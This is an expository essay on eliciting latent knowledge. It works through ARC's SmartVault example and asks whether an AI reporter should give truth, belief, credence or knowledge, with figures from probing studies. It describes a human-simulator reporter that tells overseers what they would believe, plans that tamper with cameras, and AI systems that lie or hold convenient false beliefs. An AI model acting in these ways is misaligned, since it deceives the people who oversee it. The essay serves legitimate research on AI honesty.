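# Belief, credence, truth or knowledge: what a reporter should tell us about an AI model's view of the world

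## The predictor, the reporter and what could be reported

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on aligning powerful AI systems with human aims, published the first full account of the problem. In that account, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to take a model that predicts what cameras will show and train it to tell people about events the cameras miss.

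*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" to mean hidden from the person who asks the questions. One of its examples is a drone that streams its camera picture and laser range measurements to an operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone's software may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

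The meaning of "knowledge", the other word in the name, is less settled. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions that followed the report, describes the goal as honest answers to straightforward questions whose right answer the model knows, but Friedl and colleagues define ELK as getting a system to report its beliefs honestly. The difference hardly matters when the system is certain and correct, but the two descriptions can call for different answers when it is unsure or wrong. Other definitions of the goal are also possible.

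### The SmartVault

ARC's standard example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (parts that act on the room, such as locks and traps). Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so they have an AI do it.

The core of that AI is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate those judgments, and a search procedure tries action sequences until it finds one whose predicted video should please the owner.

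People judge only the video, not the room itself. Some action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for lay readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The video looks perfect, so the human approves the plan that the search found, even though it loses the diamond.

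More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat the extra cameras too, and partly because they dislike the idea of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They look to the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has interfered with the camera, then its computation must take the interference into account somewhere, and the owner needs a way to extract that information.

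The reporter answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the simplest design, it is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor's neural network, so it shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. People can train it on easy cases, such as episodes where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will continue to answer honestly in hard cases, where nobody can supply the right label.

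### Two Bayes nets

To say precisely how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net gives the probability of each value of a variable given the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. One variable could be whether the diamond is in the room, and another could be the voltage on a particular wire.

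The predictor is given the first part of the video and the planned actions. It computes the probability of every combination of values for all the other variables, and uses these probabilities to forecast the second part of the video. We can picture this as a list of possible worlds, each with a probability. The predictor removes the worlds that do not fit its observations and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they again sum to one.

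The human does something similar with a different net. After watching the whole video and seeing the list of actions, the human infers what probably happened and answers questions from that. The two nets may represent the world with different variables. The human may have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this example, because the reporter can find the point that contains diamond and check which of the human's options it falls under.

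A reporter that works this way is a direct translator, which maps the predictor's representation of the situation onto the human's variables. The alternative is a human simulator, which takes from the predictor only the video and the actions, runs the human's reasoning on them, and gives the answer a human would have reached. Christiano and colleagues write that the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe" and the human simulator what the human "would believe".

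The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the easy training cases, because there the human sees what really happened. Training that rewards correct answers therefore does not favour the direct translator. If the human labellers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake and scores better. Friedl and colleagues prove that even flawless grading during training does not rule out the human simulator, which they call the "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be a person. The training method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the grader would err in some situation outside the training set and the method does not favour one agent over another when both perform equally well in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing models for stricter oversight, still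 explains ELK using the same two reporters.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. They use the simplification as a test, because a training method that fails even when the predictor is this simple is not a general solution.

The contrast between the two reporters settles whose view the answer should express, but not what form the answer should take. The predictor's view is a probability distribution over possible worlds, while a question like "Is the diamond there?" invites a one-word answer. ARC's report uses both forms. In the SmartVault illustrations, the reporter answers "yes" or "no". In an appendix with a fully worked toy universe based on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, the intended translator adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which the object is at the place in question and reports the total.

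### Truth, belief, credence and knowledge

Several words that everyday speech runs together need separating before one can compare the options.

Whether a claim is true depends on how things are, not on what anyone can show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a coin that someone flips and never checks. It may be true that the coin landed heads even though nobody can tell. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, whether or not the speaker believes it.

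To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief can be wrong. When philosophers write about knowledge, they usually use "belief" to mean outright belief, which is close to being sure or having settled the question. A spectator who only thinks the home team is more likely to win does not have an outright belief that it will win. An answer is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, whether or not that belief is true.

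A best guess requires less than outright belief. It is the answer the speaker gives the highest probability (the mode, in statistics), and when there are several options, that probability may be well under half. Friedl and colleagues base their formal definition of honesty on the best guess, counting an answer as honest if the agent gives no other answer a higher probability.

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. If the best guess about the weather is "the sun is shining", a report of credences would be "sunshine 0.6, rain 0.2, fog 0.2".

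Calibration is a property of many credences taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30 percent of the claims given probability 0.3 turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. A single outcome cannot show that a credence of 0.3 was badly calibrated.

On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. A person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses, as when someone is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails and happens to be right. Most philosophers now think these three conditions are not enough because of Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck.

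A plain question does not make clear which of these the questioner wants. Friedl and colleagues list four ways an unsure agent could interpret a question about some quantity: as asking whether there is a value it believes to be right, what credence it gives to each value, what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. They adopt the best-guess reading and note that each of the others would need its own definition of honesty.

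### One case, five answers

Suppose the search produces a plan that includes repeatedly reading the same location in the vault's memory. Christiano and colleagues give this as an example of an action that looks innocent. The predictor has learned that such reading can corrupt neighbouring memory and so help to take over the camera. A human can see the memory access but doesn't think it matters.

Some invented round numbers make the consequences easy to follow. In the predictor's model, out of 100 attempted robberies under this plan, the robber visibly gets away with the diamond in 90. In 3 the vault stops the robber. In the other 7 the robber takes the diamond while the corrupted camera goes on showing it. Now suppose the camera does show a diamond. That strikes out the 90 open thefts and leaves 10 cases, in 3 of which the diamond is really there:

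3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3

The human agrees about the 3 successful defences but thinks that tampering happens only once in a thousand attempts, which is 0.1 in 100. The same calculation with these figures gives 3 / (3 + 0.1), or about 0.97, so the human will say that the diamond is there.

In this run, one of the lucky ones, the vault stopped the robber and the diamond is on its pedestal. The table gives each kind of reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still there?", and the answer it would give if the diamond were gone but the camera picture were the same.

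| What the reporter gives | Diamond there (the actual case) | Diamond gone, same picture |
|---|---|---|
| What a human would conclude (human simulator) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The truth | "Yes" | "No" |
| The predictor's best guess | "No" | "No" |
| The predictor's credence | "30%" | "30%" |
| Only what the predictor holds at 95% certainty or more | No answer | No answer |

The human simulator is right here by accident. Its "yes" comes from a model of the world in which tampering hardly ever happens, and it would have said "yes" even if the pedestal had been empty. If the predictor's figures are correct, the human simulator would be wrong about seven out of ten videos of this kind. The best-guess reporter would be wrong about three, including this one, where its answer is honest but false.

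Only the truth report differs between the two columns, which makes it an odd target for a reporter. By assumption, the predictor's state is the same whether or not the diamond is there, with credence 0.3 that it is and 0.7 that it isn't. A reporter working from that state can't distinguish the two cases, so it could match the truth every time only by luck or with other information.

The credence report of "30%" is compatible with both a diamond and an empty pedestal. We could fault it only over many similar cases, if the share with real diamonds were far from 30 percent. The cautious reporter gives no answer because "yes" at 0.3 and "no" at 0.7 are both well below its threshold. It approximates a reporter that tells people only what the model knows. The two can differ because a model can be 95 percent certain of something false, and nobody can know something that is false.

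These differences matter when someone grades the answers. If the owner walks into the vault, finds the diamond, and marks each reporter against what is there, the human simulator gets full marks and the best-guess reporter gets none, although the best-guess reporter is the one that passed on what the predictor had worked out. It is less obvious how to mark the credence report. In an appendix on labelling data, Christiano and colleagues ask whether, if the diamond stayed in the room, a reporter that gave this a probability of 10 percent answered worse than one that gave it 90 percent. They expect that technical methods can handle the scoring, for example by drawing many samples from the model to estimate its probabilities. But someone must first decide which answer training should reward. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.3 that the diamond is there, and it is, there is a case for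 each of "yes", "no", "30%" and silence.

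## The case for reporting what the model believes

Christiano and colleagues usually write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, often with quotation marks around the verb. They use the word mainly to decide when a reporter has failed. But the reporter they hope for, the direct translator, reports belief, because it passes on the predictor's view of the vault whether that view is right or wrong.

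### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game between two roles. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One convincing situation is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The players therefore need a rule for what counts as a bad answer, and the rule is that the model must have known better.

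The model must understand the question. Christiano and colleagues accept that it does if it can predict how people would answer nearly any hypothetical question that might clarify the terms. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds, and about things being "still in the room", has what it needs to interpret "Is the diamond still in the room?" correctly.

The answer must also be unambiguously wrong. The question has to concern something concrete that a human can easily grasp, and the case has to be clear. Someone who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has plainly robbed the vault. It is less clear whether someone who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years has done so, so the breaker should not rely on that example.

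Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while denying that the event took place. For example, the breaker wins if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because the plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, but the reporter answers that the real diamond is still there.

The reporter is only required to tell us what the model knows, so a false answer doesn't count as a failure if the model itself is mistaken. Suppose the predictor, like the human, has never learned that the plan of repeatedly reading one location in the vault's memory can corrupt the camera. It predicts that the vault will stop the robber and the camera will show a diamond. In fact the robber takes the diamond and the camera goes on showing it. The reporter has told the owner that the diamond is safe, which is false, even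 though the question was clear. The breaker still can't use this as a counterexample, because nothing in the model represented the theft.

Under the same conditions, the breaker cannot use some dishonest answers. When the predictor gave a probability of 0.3 that the diamond was there, the human simulator's "yes" happened to be true, so the breaker could not use that run. Even if the diamond had been gone, the breaker would have had to argue that a model with a credence of only 0.7 "knew" it was gone. A sensible breaker would instead look for a video where the predictor is nearly certain of a theft that did happen. But in that case the truth, the best guess, the credence and the knowledge all lead to the same answer, so the conditions don't settle which of them a reporter should give when they differ. To settle that, we need to know what Christiano and colleagues expect of the direct translator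 when the predictor is wrong.

### When the predictor is wrong too

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a way to get better labels, in which a trusted human operates the vault, tries to trick other people who are watching, and then labels the recordings. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator's label contradicts this conclusion, so training penalizes a reporter that imitates the observer. It does not penalize the direct translator, provided the predictor detected weakness 9.

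But the operator may also find a trick that deceives the predictor. In that case, Christiano and colleagues write in a parenthesis, "the direct translator would also get dinged for answering incorrectly". They add only that they hope it will avoid unnecessary penalties, and do not suggest that it should have answered differently. They still want this translator as their reporter, even though its answer is false.

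The breaker next uses the same point to propose a bad reporter that runs the human's reasoning as thoroughly as it can, checking for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would go wrong only where the predictor had missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator would go wrong there too, so no training example favours the direct translator. The two would differ only later, when a more capable AI tampers by exploiting some fact about transistors that no human knows, and only the direct translator reports it.

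The operator's labels record what happened, while the intended reporter gives what the predictor believes. Training on those labels therefore penalises an honest answer whenever the operator deceives the predictor, a consequence that Christiano and colleagues do not draw out. The lenient scoring rule in their appendix on data errors does not prevent this. Under that rule, an answer incurs a loss of 1 if a human finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative, and 0 otherwise. They reason that if the data are close enough to perfect, an honest answer will never lose such a comparison. But if the predictor has been deceived into believing that the diamond is there, the honest answer "the diamond is there" loses to "the diamond is gone". Their reasoning works only if the near-perfect data leave out the cases that deceive the predictor, and identifying those cases would require some independent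 way of telling what the predictor believes.

### What "knows" means in the problem statement

Another appendix states the problem without the SmartVault. It starts from an ordinary model trained for some task, the "unaligned benchmark". A solution to ELK produces a modified model that does the same task about as well and as fast, and can also answer questions in natural language. When the modified model answers A, it must not unambiguously "know" that A is worse than some other answer A′.

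Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Until then, human judgment decides. They do list features that, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knew A′ to be the better answer. Applied to the SmartVault, with "the diamond is there" as A and "the diamond is gone" as A′, the features are roughly these:

- The question is clearly about something in the real world, here the diamond's location, and the two answers are very different.
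- The diamond's location has observable effects that humans roughly understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases that humans can judge if training rewarded it for doing so.
- The location matters to the model's original task, because the best forecast of the video depends on it.
- Something in the model's computation is robustly correlated with the location, and the correlation helps the model forecast well.
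- On this particular video, that same part of the computation makes the forecast do much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond were there.

They do not claim that these features are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model might have all of them and still intuitively lack knowledge.

The last two features come closest to an account of what knowing is. They require an internal state that varies with the diamond's location and improves the forecast because it does, but they don't require the model to be conscious or to have reasons it could state. A deceived predictor lacks the final feature, because the diamond's absence does nothing to improve its forecast. So truth is part of what Christiano and colleagues mean by knowledge, as it is in the philosophers' analysis. But they use knowledge to identify clear failures, and they don't require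 the reporter to leave out whatever falls short of it.

Read strictly, the problem statement doesn't require a model to report its beliefs. It only rules out answers that the model knows to be worse than some alternative. A model with no idea where the diamond is could therefore give any answer, and one that thinks the diamond was slightly more likely stolen than not could still repeat what a human would think. The direct translator meets a higher standard because it reports the predictor's view even when the predictor is uncertain.

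Truth also plays a role in translation. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor makes good predictions because its variables correspond in some real way to the world, and that the same is true of the human's variables. A direct translator should in effect combine these correspondences, going from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the human's variables. They admit that they can't say exactly how this would work or why such a translation must exist.

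On this view, the world determines what the predictor's internal states mean, but those states can still be wrong. If some pattern of activity normally occurs only when a diamond is on the pedestal, the reporter should translate it as "there is a diamond on the pedestal". If the pattern occurs one day when the pedestal is empty, that translation is still correct, although the resulting sentence is false. Similarly, a court interpreter can correctly translate a witness's mistaken testimony.

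A report of belief also cannot simply repeat the model's own theory word for word. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma (bad air). If ten people fell ill after a party, they would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, they would want it to say that miasma was not the cause. An AI that denied that miasma exists in both cases would be correct about medicine, but its overseers could not tell an outbreak from a poisoning. Christiano and colleagues think the human concept of miasma is too poor for this to be an unambiguous failure, so they would not accept the case as a counterexample.

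### The argument, step by step

The report by Christiano and colleagues contains the parts of an argument for reporting belief, though it doesn't set them out in one place. A reporter can pass on only the information the predictor has, so requiring it to tell the truth confuses poor prediction with dishonest reporting, and the two need different remedies. People are also safer if they know what a system predicts when it uses those predictions to choose plans. The reporter should therefore give the predictor's belief, even when that belief is false.

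Information theory gives a precise version of the claim that a reporter can pass on only what the predictor has. Let W be the state of the world, S the predictor's internal state and R the reporter's answer. If the reporter works from S alone, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The answer can't contain more information about the world than the predictor's state does.

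But a model's internal state can contain information that the model has not turned into a belief. For example, it may include the raw camera picture, in which a faint reflection reveals that a photograph is taped over the lens. Even if the predictor draws no conclusion from the reflection, a cleverer reporter could. Reporters can also contribute knowledge of their own, as the human simulator does with its model of human reasoning. The inequality alone therefore does not show that a reporter can tell us nothing beyond what the model believes.

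The missing premise is a limit on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the original model. A reporter that regularly worked out more than the predictor would have to be a better predictor, and building one is a different project. With this premise added, the step is reasonable for a powerful predictor with a modest reporter attached. It is weaker if a little extra computation would let the reporter correct the predictor's mistakes.

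Scoring reporters on truth alone hides the difference between a predictor that is wrong and a reporter that misstates what the predictor believes. Suppose the reporters in two vaults each answer 90 of 100 tests correctly and fail on ten thefts. In the first vault, the predictor missed the thefts and the reporter passed on its mistaken view. In the second, the predictor detected them, but the reporter told the owner what a human would have concluded from the video. More data or better sensors should help the first vault, because the reporter's answers will improve as the predictor does. They won't necessarily help the second, because its reporter will get such videos wrong however well the predictor understands the world. The second vault's owner needs to change how the reporter learns.

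This is the strongest part of the argument, but it is hard to apply. To tell the two vaults apart, someone has to find out what each predictor believed, which is what ELK is supposed to make possible. Christiano and colleagues rely on a correct forecast combined with a false denial as evidence, but this is available only when the hidden event affects something the predictor has to forecast. If a theft doesn't affect any future video, training doesn't favor a predictor that works out that it happened.

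The danger in planning is that the search may choose a plan whose video looks good only because of tampering. If people can ask whether the video shows what is really happening, they can reject every plan for which the answer is "no", without understanding how the tampering works. Reporting the predictor's beliefs is enough for this when the search favours a plan because the predictor predicts successful tampering, since the predictor then believes that the video is misleading.

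Christiano and colleagues go further and argue that the predictor could not have forecast the video correctly unless it "knew" about the tampering. But a naive predictor that expects the diamond to stay where it is will also forecast a picture of a diamond, and if a thief has taped up a photograph, the forecast will be right for the wrong reason. Their own list of features handles this case better, since it includes whether the forecast succeeded because of a state that tracks the diamond. They also observe that a faked scene could look like almost anything, and looks normal only because someone made it look that way. The predictor has probably foreseen the faking if it is part of the AI's own plan, but may be unaware of it if an outside thief is responsible.

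### What a false belief is worth

The owner wants to keep the diamond, and may object that an honest report of a false belief doesn't help with that. To see how strong this objection is, suppose the search finds 500 plans whose predicted videos all show a diamond. Of these, 100 would keep it safe. Another 300 would lose it while a doctored picture hides the loss, as the predictor foresees. The remaining 100 would lose it in a way the predictor has not foreseen.

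An owner who has only the videos and picks a plan at random has a 20 percent chance (100/500) of keeping the diamond. A reporter of belief exposes the 300 plans in which the model foresees tampering, which leaves 200 plans and raises the chance to 50 percent (100/200). A reporter that always told the truth would raise it to 100 percent.

Defenders of reporting belief can reply that the 100 unforeseen failures were already among the options before anyone questioned the reporter. The owner loses nothing that this model could have provided, and the remedy for the remaining failures is a better predictor. Christiano and colleagues argue similarly, in discussing hostile AI systems, that an AI oblivious to the possibility of an adversary can't defend people against one.

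The reply holds only if the owner's other precautions stay the same. An owner who hears "the diamond is safe" from a reporter with a reputation for honesty may stop sending a guard to look, and then a false belief leaves them worse off. Christiano and colleagues recommend keeping many independent sensors, though not relying on them. They also suggest training a variety of reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Using several reporters is a sensible protection against a dishonest reporter, but much less so against a mistaken predictor, because they all read the same predictor.

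A powerful search makes matters worse, because the more plans it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor wrongly considers safe. If the unforeseen failures in the example rose from 100 to 900 while the number of safe plans stayed the same, the owner's chance of getting a safe plan after an honest report would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. The report would still remove every plan with foreseen tampering, but most of the danger would now come from unforeseen failures.

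### Others who ask for belief

The research group EleutherAI refers to both belief and knowledge in its description of ELK, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It says people lack a sure way to understand the beliefs of the models they train, and so may be unable to recover what those models know. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Either model could be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues explicitly include belief in their formal definition of honesty.

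A similar standard applies to a present-day system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the AI company wants from its model Claude, says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. Claude can follow this rule and still be mistaken. It can also comply by saying nothing, whereas the owner of the SmartVault needs an answer. ELK is also motivated by the worry that a model's words may not express its view at all, and a written rule doesn't show whether training has made them do so.

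Popular accounts often leave belief out. Astral Codex Ten presents the AI's options as telling the truth or telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is true. The Alignment Research Center sometimes writes this way too. Its *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, because it is "faithfully conveying what happened". That description is accurate only if the predictor can tell the two worlds apart. If it can't, the direct translator will also answer "yes" in both.

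## The case for reporting what is true

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) deliberately ask for truth instead of belief. They want norms or laws for what AI systems say to people, and they prefer requiring these systems to be truthful to requiring them to be honest. Their main worry is AI "lies", by which they mean falsehoods that are "actively selected for". For instance, a shopping assistant trained to maximise sales may come to make false claims about products because such claims sell.

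### A standard that outsiders can check

One of their reasons is that truthfulness is much easier to check than honesty. Suppose a vault company's chatbot tells customers that nobody has ever robbed the company's vaults. An inspector can compare this with police reports and insurance claims. To check whether the chatbot was honest, the inspector would need to know what it believed, and there is no agreed way to find that out. It may not even have beliefs in the relevant sense. Regulators can apply a standard of truthfulness either way, without waiting for a theory of AI minds.

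A rule that requires only honesty also leaves a loophole, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". If the developer rewards the chatbot for reassuring customers, training could produce a chatbot that represents the robberies internally and denies them, or one whose picture of the world leaves them out. The second chatbot is honest, but it misleads customers just as badly, and its developer profits from the false belief. A truthfulness standard would still fault it, because what it tells customers is false.

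The loophole is narrower for the SmartVault's predictor because its training rewards accurate forecasts of the video. A false belief about anything that affects the video makes those forecasts worse, even if someone would find the belief convenient. This protection doesn't cover facts that never affect the video. It also weakens if people train the predictor and reporter together and reward answers that please them, since that reward can then change the predictor's beliefs too.

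Evans and colleagues propose banning "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A ban on every false statement would be too strict, because no system can be right about everything. Christiano and colleagues excuse any answer that reflects the predictor's own mistake, such as "the diamond is safe" when the predictor has missed a trick. Under the negligence standard, that answer would be unacceptable if most comparable systems would have detected the trick.

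The negligence standard seems better for a company selling vaults, because customers care about the whole product and not about which component went wrong. It is less useful for ELK, which concerns questions whose answers people can't check. If no inspector can discover whether the diamond is real, nobody can enforce a rule against false statements about it. Evans and colleagues also warn that political interests might capture the institutions that would do the checking and use them for censorship or propaganda.

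### Scoring against correct labels

Researchers usually test elicitation methods on questions with known answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built an early set of models for such tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name Bob appears. In addition problems, for example, the model with Bob in its prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

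The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to detect either. Bob's prompts separate the two, because a probe that has learned to detect the correct answer will keep giving it, while one that has learned to predict the output will repeat Bob's errors. ELK's two reporters present the same difficulty because they also agree throughout training.

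Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They set a floor with probes trained on Bob's labels and a ceiling with probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and asked how much of the gap a method recovered:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

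The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between Alice's and Bob's prompts. In a harder test, probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and then tested on Bob's hard ones. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap. Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

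These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to find a model's view behind its words. But a correct label can stand in for the model's belief only if the model has the right answer. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume "the AI is knowledgeable but its behavior is untrusted". Their fine-tuning makes this assumption more plausible because it teaches the models the right answers in Alice's prompts. Dividing by the gap also helps, because it compares a probe with what other probes can extract from the same models rather than with a perfect score.

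The assumption still fails for some questions. If a model is wrong about 10 questions in 100, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will score 90, and the other 10 will look like the probe's errors. On the hard questions about who wrote which book, floor and ceiling were both 0.64. The models had apparently learned little about the less popular books, and with almost no gap to divide by, the scores were meaningless, ranging from about −24 to 5. The scores for regional capitals were also noisy because the gap was small, with a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93. Mallen and colleagues attribute the small gaps on both sets to the difficulty of teaching the models Bob's errors.

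Another problem is that four of the twelve sets of questions ask what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks that a certain city is the capital of its region. A model that answers in line with Bob's errors has described Bob correctly, so an output that is "untruthful" about the city is arguably a truthful answer to the question.

Scoring against truth remains common. *MechELK* (2026) proposes an elicitation method based on language models' internal features, and defines elicitation accuracy as the share of questions on which the elicited answer matches the ground truth. One of its benchmarks again uses quirky models, on the assumption that they still know the correct answers. But in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that models trained to lie for research often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They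 conclude that earlier results on lie detection, both positive and negative, are hard to interpret. To address this, they built 13 test models and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

### Two referees

Scoring against truth would be easier to defend if we could say when a true answer and an honest answer must be the same. Friedl and colleagues try to do this with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. They use one diagram, the objective model, for how the environment works and another, the subjective model, for how the agent thinks it works.

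For a question about some variable Y, the truthful answer is the value in the objective model, and the honest answer is the agent's best guess according to the subjective one:

Pr_A(Y = answer | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = any other value | observations)

The subscript A marks the agent's own probabilities. Friedl and colleagues remark that an agent can always be honest, but that truthfulness may be too much to ask of one that doesn't know everything.

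They illustrate the difference with two football referees who rely on their linesmen's reports to decide whether a player is offside. One referee trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 percent of the time. Once, they wrongly report an offside, and he calls it. His answer is honest but false, even though his picture of the world was accurate and nobody in his position could have done better.

The other referee wrongly thinks someone has bribed his linesmen, who are honest and never make a mistake. They correctly report that a goal was onside, but he distrusts them and rules it offside. He too is honest and wrong, although this time he had all the information he needed and didn't use it because of his false belief about the linesmen.

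An honest agent can say something false because it observes too little or misunderstands what it observes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide once both obstacles are gone.

To rule out the trusting referee's problem, they require the agent to be in a position to guess correctly. Whatever it observes, one value of Y must be objectively the most likely, and that value must almost always be the true one. This condition is strong because it means the observations settle the answer for anyone who understands them.

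They rule out the suspicious referee's problem by requiring the agent to be capable. They measure capability by regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A capable agent must have low regret under a wide range of changes to its environment, not just in the situations where it trained. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent must have a nearly correct causal model, and that the errors in the model's probabilities shrink in proportion to the agent's regret.

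If the observations settle the answer, the objective model gives the true value a probability of 1. The agent's probability is lower by at most a constant times its regret. For example, if the constant were 4 and the regret 0.1, the agent would give the true value a probability of at least 0.6. Since that is more than half, the true value must be its best guess. So when regret is low enough, an answer about Y is honest if and only if it is true.

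If an inspector knows that an agent is capable enough and has seen enough to answer correctly, the truth standard becomes a test of honesty. A false answer then shows that the agent is dishonest, and the inspector needs no access to its beliefs. But if the agent may have been misled or confused, a false answer is much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

The theorem guarantees that truth and belief agree only where the evidence leaves no doubt, so it also doesn't cover the SmartVault case in which the predictor's credence is 0.3. The observations there don't settle the question even if all the predictor's figures are right.

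### Truth as a training signal

Rewarding truth can still encourage an agent to report its belief when the two differ. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and that the trusting referee earns a reward for each correct call. His best strategy is to follow his linesmen, because he expects to be right 99 times in 100 if he follows them and once in 100 if he contradicts them.

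If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the reward an agent expects for an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. To maximise its expected reward, the agent should therefore give the answer it considers most likely, which is the honest answer on this definition. The suspicious referee would also expect to do best by saying what he believes.

This largely answers the worry that the SmartVault operator's labels penalise an honest reporter whenever the predictor is wrong. The best available policy can still lose on some occasions. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that the diamond is gone expects a score of 0.7 from saying "gone" and 0.3 from saying "there". If the diamond survives, the honest agent misses a point, but that gives it no reason to change its answer.

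We can therefore train an agent to report what it believes by rewarding it for answers that are true. Supporters of a truth standard get a reward that depends only on outside facts, and those who want belief reported get an agent that does best by giving its own best guess, even when that guess is false. No reward could get a more accurate answer from the same beliefs, although the corrections may teach the agent to form better ones. The suspicious referee, for example, may eventually notice that the review always agrees with his linesmen.

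The argument treats the agent that has the beliefs and the agent that gives the answers as the same, while ARC's design allows a separate reporter to read a predictor that no longer changes. The reporter may then learn to correct the predictor. For example, the predictor might give a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is present in each of 100 training videos, when it is gone in 60 of them because the operator deliberately included tricks that had fooled the predictor. Answering "gone" would score 60 points on these videos and answering "there" would score 40, so training on truth favours a reporter that contradicts the predictor. Its answers might be useful, but they would no longer report what the predictor believes. Anyone who wants belief reported would have to keep the share of such tricks in the training data close to what the predictor expects.

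### Graders who make mistakes

It is also generous to assume that the review is infallible. In practice, a person or mechanism grades the answers, and the agent earns its reward by agreeing with the grader. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes by the grader from those an agent can learn to predict.

Random mistakes need not do much harm. Let p be the referee's credence that a player is offside, and let the reviewers get any call wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. Calling offside then earns an expected reward of

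p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

As long as e is below one half, this grows with p. The referee still does best by making the call he thinks is more likely to be right, even if the reviewers are wrong 20 percent of the time.

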